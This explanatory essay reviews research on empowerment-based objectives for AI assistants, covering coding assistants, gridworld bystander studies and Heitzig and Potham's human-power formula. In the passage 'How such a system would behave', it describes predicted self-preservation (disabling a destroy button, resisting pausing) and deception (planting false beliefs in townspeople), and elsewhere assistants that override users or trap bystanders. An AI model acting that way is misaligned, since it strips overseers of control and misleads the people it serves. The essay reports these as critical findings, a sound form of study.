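Most of this research uses a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Suppose a walker stands at a crossroads. Let A be the path she takes, S′ the place where she ends up, and H an observer's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information between her action and its result is

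I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

This is how much of the observer's uncertainty about the result disappears when he learns which path she took.

If four equally likely paths lead to four different places, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and ends with none, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Now suppose that a landslide diverts one path, so that two of them lead to the same place. She will end up there half the time and at each of the other two places a quarter of the time. The mutual information falls to

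½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Empowerment in its original sense is a channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is her situation, and the maximum is over all the ways she could assign probabilities to the paths. Before the landslide the capacity is 2 bits. Afterwards it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is slightly more than 1.5 because she could choose her paths to reach each of the three places equally often. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that when nothing depends on chance, capacity is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach.

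Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. If the walker always goes north, her effective empowerment is zero, because an observer learns nothing new from seeing which path she took. Her capacity before the landslide is still 2 bits. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker, who maximises capacity by climbing to the peak, where many trails are open to her, and maximises effective empowerment by going down different trails at different times.

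Capacity doesn't change when the cafeteria director swaps two visible dishes, but effective empowerment depends on what customers do. If Joe always takes whichever dish is in front, his effective empowerment is zero. It is also zero for a customer who loves cake and always takes it, while a customer who chooses by tossing a coin scores one bit. Effective empowerment can therefore be low for someone who knows exactly what she wants and gets it.

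### Trapped walkers, moon landings and soup

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared empowerment with goal inference in a small simulated grid. Four boxes surrounded a simulated person, and only a robot could move them. One version of the robot inferred the person's goal from her movements. Another ignored her goal and maximised the number of states that she and the boxes could reach.

| How the robot chose its actions | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
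|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it worked. When it failed, the robot had put a box on top of the person's goal. She then waited beside the box. Her waiting gave the robot no further evidence of where she wanted to go, so it left the box there, whereas an empowerment-maximising robot would have moved it.

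Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a spacecraft in a video game while a program adjusted their controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they used a substitute, the spread of positions that the craft reached in ten random continuations. Players landed 33% of the time when the program's reward included this measure and 17% when it didn't. But when the researchers gave it too much weight, the program overrode the players and kept the craft hovering.

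The goal of the game is to land, but once the craft has landed it can't go anywhere else. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example of the same conflict. Having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop families having children.

Myers and colleagues replaced capacity with effective empowerment, partly because an assistant can estimate it from the behaviour it sees. They add it up over time:

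E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a state at some random later time, and γ discounts the future. They tested the method in a cooking game, where a program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person. In three kitchens, teams with their assistant scored 72, 8.4 and 91 points, compared with 60, 6.0 and 39 for teams with an assistant that inferred rewards. Teams with an assistant that acted at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69, so reward inference did worse than random action in the third kitchen. In one game, the empowering assistant ignored a nearly full pot and added an onion to the pot its partner had just started filling.

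They also proved that effective empowerment can guarantee a minimum level of reward. If a person follows the Boltzmann choice rule with reliability α, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (α/e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.718. This result assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, make a similar assumption when they use effective empowerment to measure how capable AI agents are. Ji and colleagues show that without it, a highly empowered state may give a person no help at all with the goals she is likely to have. Real goals are very uneven. Hardly anyone wants their dining chairs stacked on the table, but an even spread gives that arrangement as much weight as chairs around it.

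### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programs that suggest code as a person types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. The researchers trained an assistant to write the obvious code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

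The method starts with a finished program. The researchers pick a random point in it and ask a language model how likely the rest of the text is, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. They keep the longest continuation for which

p(next i tokens | text so far) > τ,

where τ is a threshold they choose. They then train the assistant to produce that continuation and nothing more. Suppose τ is 80% and the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 95%, 98%, 97% and 60%. The first three together have a probability of 90%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 54%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

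The link with empowerment is that

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token).

If an observer can already predict what the programmer will type, he can't learn much about the finished program by watching her type it. She therefore loses little influence by letting the assistant type it.

Eighteen people tried the assistant on one of two Python problems. For comparison, they also used the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which.

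| Measure | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The trained assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. This implies that people accepted fewer suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21, so they seem to have liked being interrupted less as well as being helped better. The trained assistant's suggestions were also only about half as long, and without comparing suggestions of equal length, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from stopping in the right places. The researchers measured what people preferred and kept, which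 doesn't show whether they solved more problems.

In a separate test, Ellis and colleagues used a larger language model to simulate the programmer on 554 competition problems. These are the results for one small assistant model.

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop at decisions | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Untrained, up to 10 tokens | 15.6% | 53.7% |
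| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 9.7% | 16.5% |

In the third row, the simulated programmer accepted short suggestions readily but still solved fewer problems, so a high acceptance rate can be misleading. The trained assistant also did best when two other models served as the assistant and when a different model simulated the programmer. But the simulated programmer accepted nearly a third of the assistant's suggestions, while real people accepted about a twelfth, so the improvement may not carry over to people.

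### What "predictable" assumes

Ellis and colleagues write that this kind of help "does not make assumptions about, or even try to infer, the human's goal". But it does rely on what programmers usually do. The language model used to judge predictability was given only the text so far, not the problem the programmer was solving. A language model also generated the training programs, standing in for a person.

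Suppose that 85% of programs that reach a certain line then sort a list in ascending order. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant will suggest ascending order to everyone, and a programmer who wants descending order has to notice and reject the suggestion. In the study with people, the researchers set the threshold, τ, much lower, at one in sixteen, so the assistant could learn continuations to which its language model gave quite a low probability as a whole.

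This is a mild assumption when a person can see each suggestion and ignore it. It matters more in the applications that Ellis and colleagues expect next, in which an assistant predicts that someone will take an action and takes it for them. Joe predictably takes the cake when it is in front, and a smoker who wants to quit predictably lights a cigarette. An assistant that automated whatever was predictable would order the cake and light the cigarette. It would infer the same thing from behaviour as an economist who relies on revealed preference, without calling it a preference.

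### Helping one person at another's expense

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that served one user in a five-by-five grid with a bystander who had her own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each row.

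| What the assistant could do | When it maximised the user's empowerment | When it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants' objectives neither rewarded nor penalised harming the bystander. One assistant occupied the square she was trying to reach. Another used boxes to narrow a passage and then stood in it. The most extreme figure comes from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze her. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistants assumed that the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's prospects, so they had already allowed for her movements.

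Some of the harm counts as harm only because the assistant is compared with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to go to that corner. A random assistant would presumably have freed her by accident now and then. Someone who compared the assistant with no assistant might call this a failure to help rather than a harm. The percentages also come from small artificial grids, so they can't show how often a household robot would get in a visitor's way.

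One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 further layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders reached their goals more often overall, but users reached theirs significantly less often. The researchers weighted the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

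### An objective for whole populations

Heitzig and Potham try to answer that question with an objective for an AI system that affects many people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a first version, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised one from explicit principles. Both replace channel capacity with the ability to reach goals. The system evaluates how well a person would do at each of a wide range of possible goals if she pursued it, without forming beliefs about which goal she has.

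Let C(g) be the probability that she would reach goal g, reduced somewhat if it would take her a long time. Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. If she can reach either of two goals for certain, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Suppose instead that she can choose only between two coin tosses, each between two different goals, so that she can reach any of four goals with a probability of one half. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. Heitzig and Potham chose this form because they want the system to make outcomes more reliable as well as more numerous.

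The next formula combines everyone's power at one time:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have one bit of power each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If the system takes away the first person's last choice, her term rises to 1 and P becomes negative, however much power the second person gains. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to protect a person's last binary choice.

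The protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away one person's bit and raising the other two to 3 bits each reduces the sum to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the formula counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that the loss of a person's last bit cannot be outweighed by gains to k other people who start with one bit each if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. For a thousand other people, ξ would need to be about 10.

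Finally, the system looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Here E is an average over possible futures, Pₜ is the value of P at time t, and γ discounts later times. The parameter η makes the system prefer steady power to a mixture of high and low, and ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. The system chooses actions with a higher L more often, but doesn't always choose the highest, because the formula may omit something important about power.

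### How such a system would behave

The objective leads to some behaviour that channel capacity would not. Suppose a diner follows the Boltzmann choice rule with α = 2, so she sometimes picks the wrong dish, and does so more often when the menu is long. With ζ = 2, the objective gives these results.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Her power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
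| 2 | 88% | 0.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.1 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 24 | 24% | 0.5 bits | 4.6 bits |

A system that maximised capacity would keep adding dishes. One that followed Heitzig and Potham's objective would stop at about (e^α − 1)/(ζ − 1) dishes, which is six here. For a more careful diner with α = 3, it would offer about 19.

The system would also check some commands before carrying them out. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and loses 1% of the value of her goal with each step of delay. In Heitzig and Potham's simplest case, the system would ask her to confirm once, because her ability to get what she wants is then 0.964, compared with 0.89 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks twice. It would also commit to particular responses to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

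Other predictions are less reassuring. The system would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it heavily or seemed likely to pause it too often. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if true beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. For instance, it might let each resident of a town think that the others were saving water.

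Heitzig and Potham (2025) derived some of these predictions from very small models and offered others as hypotheses. In their one experiment, they put a simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because there was only one person in the grid, the experiment couldn't test how the system would divide power between people.

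### A target and a test

Sugden's Opportunity Criterion is a test that a set of rules passes or fails, while empowerment and human power are quantities for a machine to increase. The difference matters when people want to use up their options. A pensioner who spends her savings on a world cruise has fewer options afterwards, but on Sugden's view she has used her opportunity and there is no problem. An assistant that maximised her future options would have a reason to talk her out of the cruise. It would have a similar reason to disable its own destroy button, even though its owner might want that option.

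The two approaches also treat unlikely wishes differently. A ban on trading coffee fails Sugden's test if Ann and Ben might both want to trade, however improbable that is. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, Ann's power to sell her coffee depends on how likely Ben is to buy it, averaged over his possible goals. If he would rarely want to, the ban reduces her power very little, and a small gain elsewhere could outweigh that loss. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could also measure the power of groups to reach collective goals. That would bring the objective closer to Sugden's strong criterion, which considers every group, though it would still allow gains for one group to outweigh losses for another.

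Heitzig and Potham's objective and Sugden's strong criterion differ most over distribution. A system following Heitzig and Potham's objective would split a sum of money equally between two people if each extra pound bought the same number of bits. Sugden's criterion protects what people already own. Heitzig and Potham's objective therefore addresses the complaint that opportunity ignores the poor, but a system following it could take Ben's property to help them.

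Heitzig and Potham, unlike Sugden, can advise the cafeteria director. Suppose that customers who want the dish in front always get it. Those who want fruit get it 80% of the time when cake is in front, and those who want cake get it 95% of the time when fruit is in front. With ζ = 2, the sum inside the formula is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64 with cake in front and 1 + 0.95² = 1.90 with fruit in front. The director should therefore put the fruit in front, even if she has no idea how many customers want it. The formula also doesn't require Joe to have one stable preference, because it can count cake and fruit as two goals that he might have at different times.

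But the 80% figure assumes that a customer who took the cake still wanted the fruit and hadn't changed his mind. The system needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't infer this model from behaviour alone. A system that doesn't infer people's goals therefore still needs an assumption about which of their choices are errors. Channel capacity avoids this assumption by ignoring behaviour, but it doesn't help the director decide what to do.

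Sugden's critics asked how to compare the opportunity offered by different sets of options, and capacity raises the same problem. When nothing depends on chance, capacity ranks menus by how many different outcomes they offer, as Pattanaik and Xu's naive rule does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this can badly mislead an assistant. Suppose one menu offers eight dishes, and another offers two dishes, each on a tray in any of 64 colours. The first gives a diner 3 bits of capacity and the second gives 7, so an assistant that maximised capacity would choose the second even if the diner only cared about the food.

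A measure of information can't detect whether people get what they asked for. Suppose a machine has eight buttons, each labelled with a different dish, and a fault makes every button deliver a dish other than the one on its label. An observer could still tell from the dish which button a diner had pressed, so the information would still be 3 bits, but a diner who trusted the labels would never get the dish she chose. Heitzig and Potham's measure would detect both this fault and the problem of options that differ only in the colour of the tray, provided its list of goals included dishes and left out tray colours. Somebody has to write that list, just as Sugden has to judge which preferences a person "might" have. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

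People who want to restrict themselves are a difficult case for Sugden, and a slightly easier one for Heitzig and Potham. Suppose a bank client might want either to save her money until December or to spend it in June. With an ordinary account, she can always spend it, but if she tries to save, she succeeds only 40% of the time. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(1 + 0.4²), or about 0.2 bits. If the bank also offers a locked account, she can be sure of reaching either goal, and her power rises to 1 bit. The measure therefore assigns value to the offer of a lock, which Sugden's rule for one person doesn't. But once she has locked her money away, she can't spend it in June, so a system that also counts her later power has a reason not to offer the lock.

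Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would help with the dining chairs and the coloured trays, since the system could learn from watching people that few of them care about such things. It would help less at the cafeteria counter, because the system would have to learn how much weight to give cake and fruit from Joe's choices, and he chooses whichever is in front.
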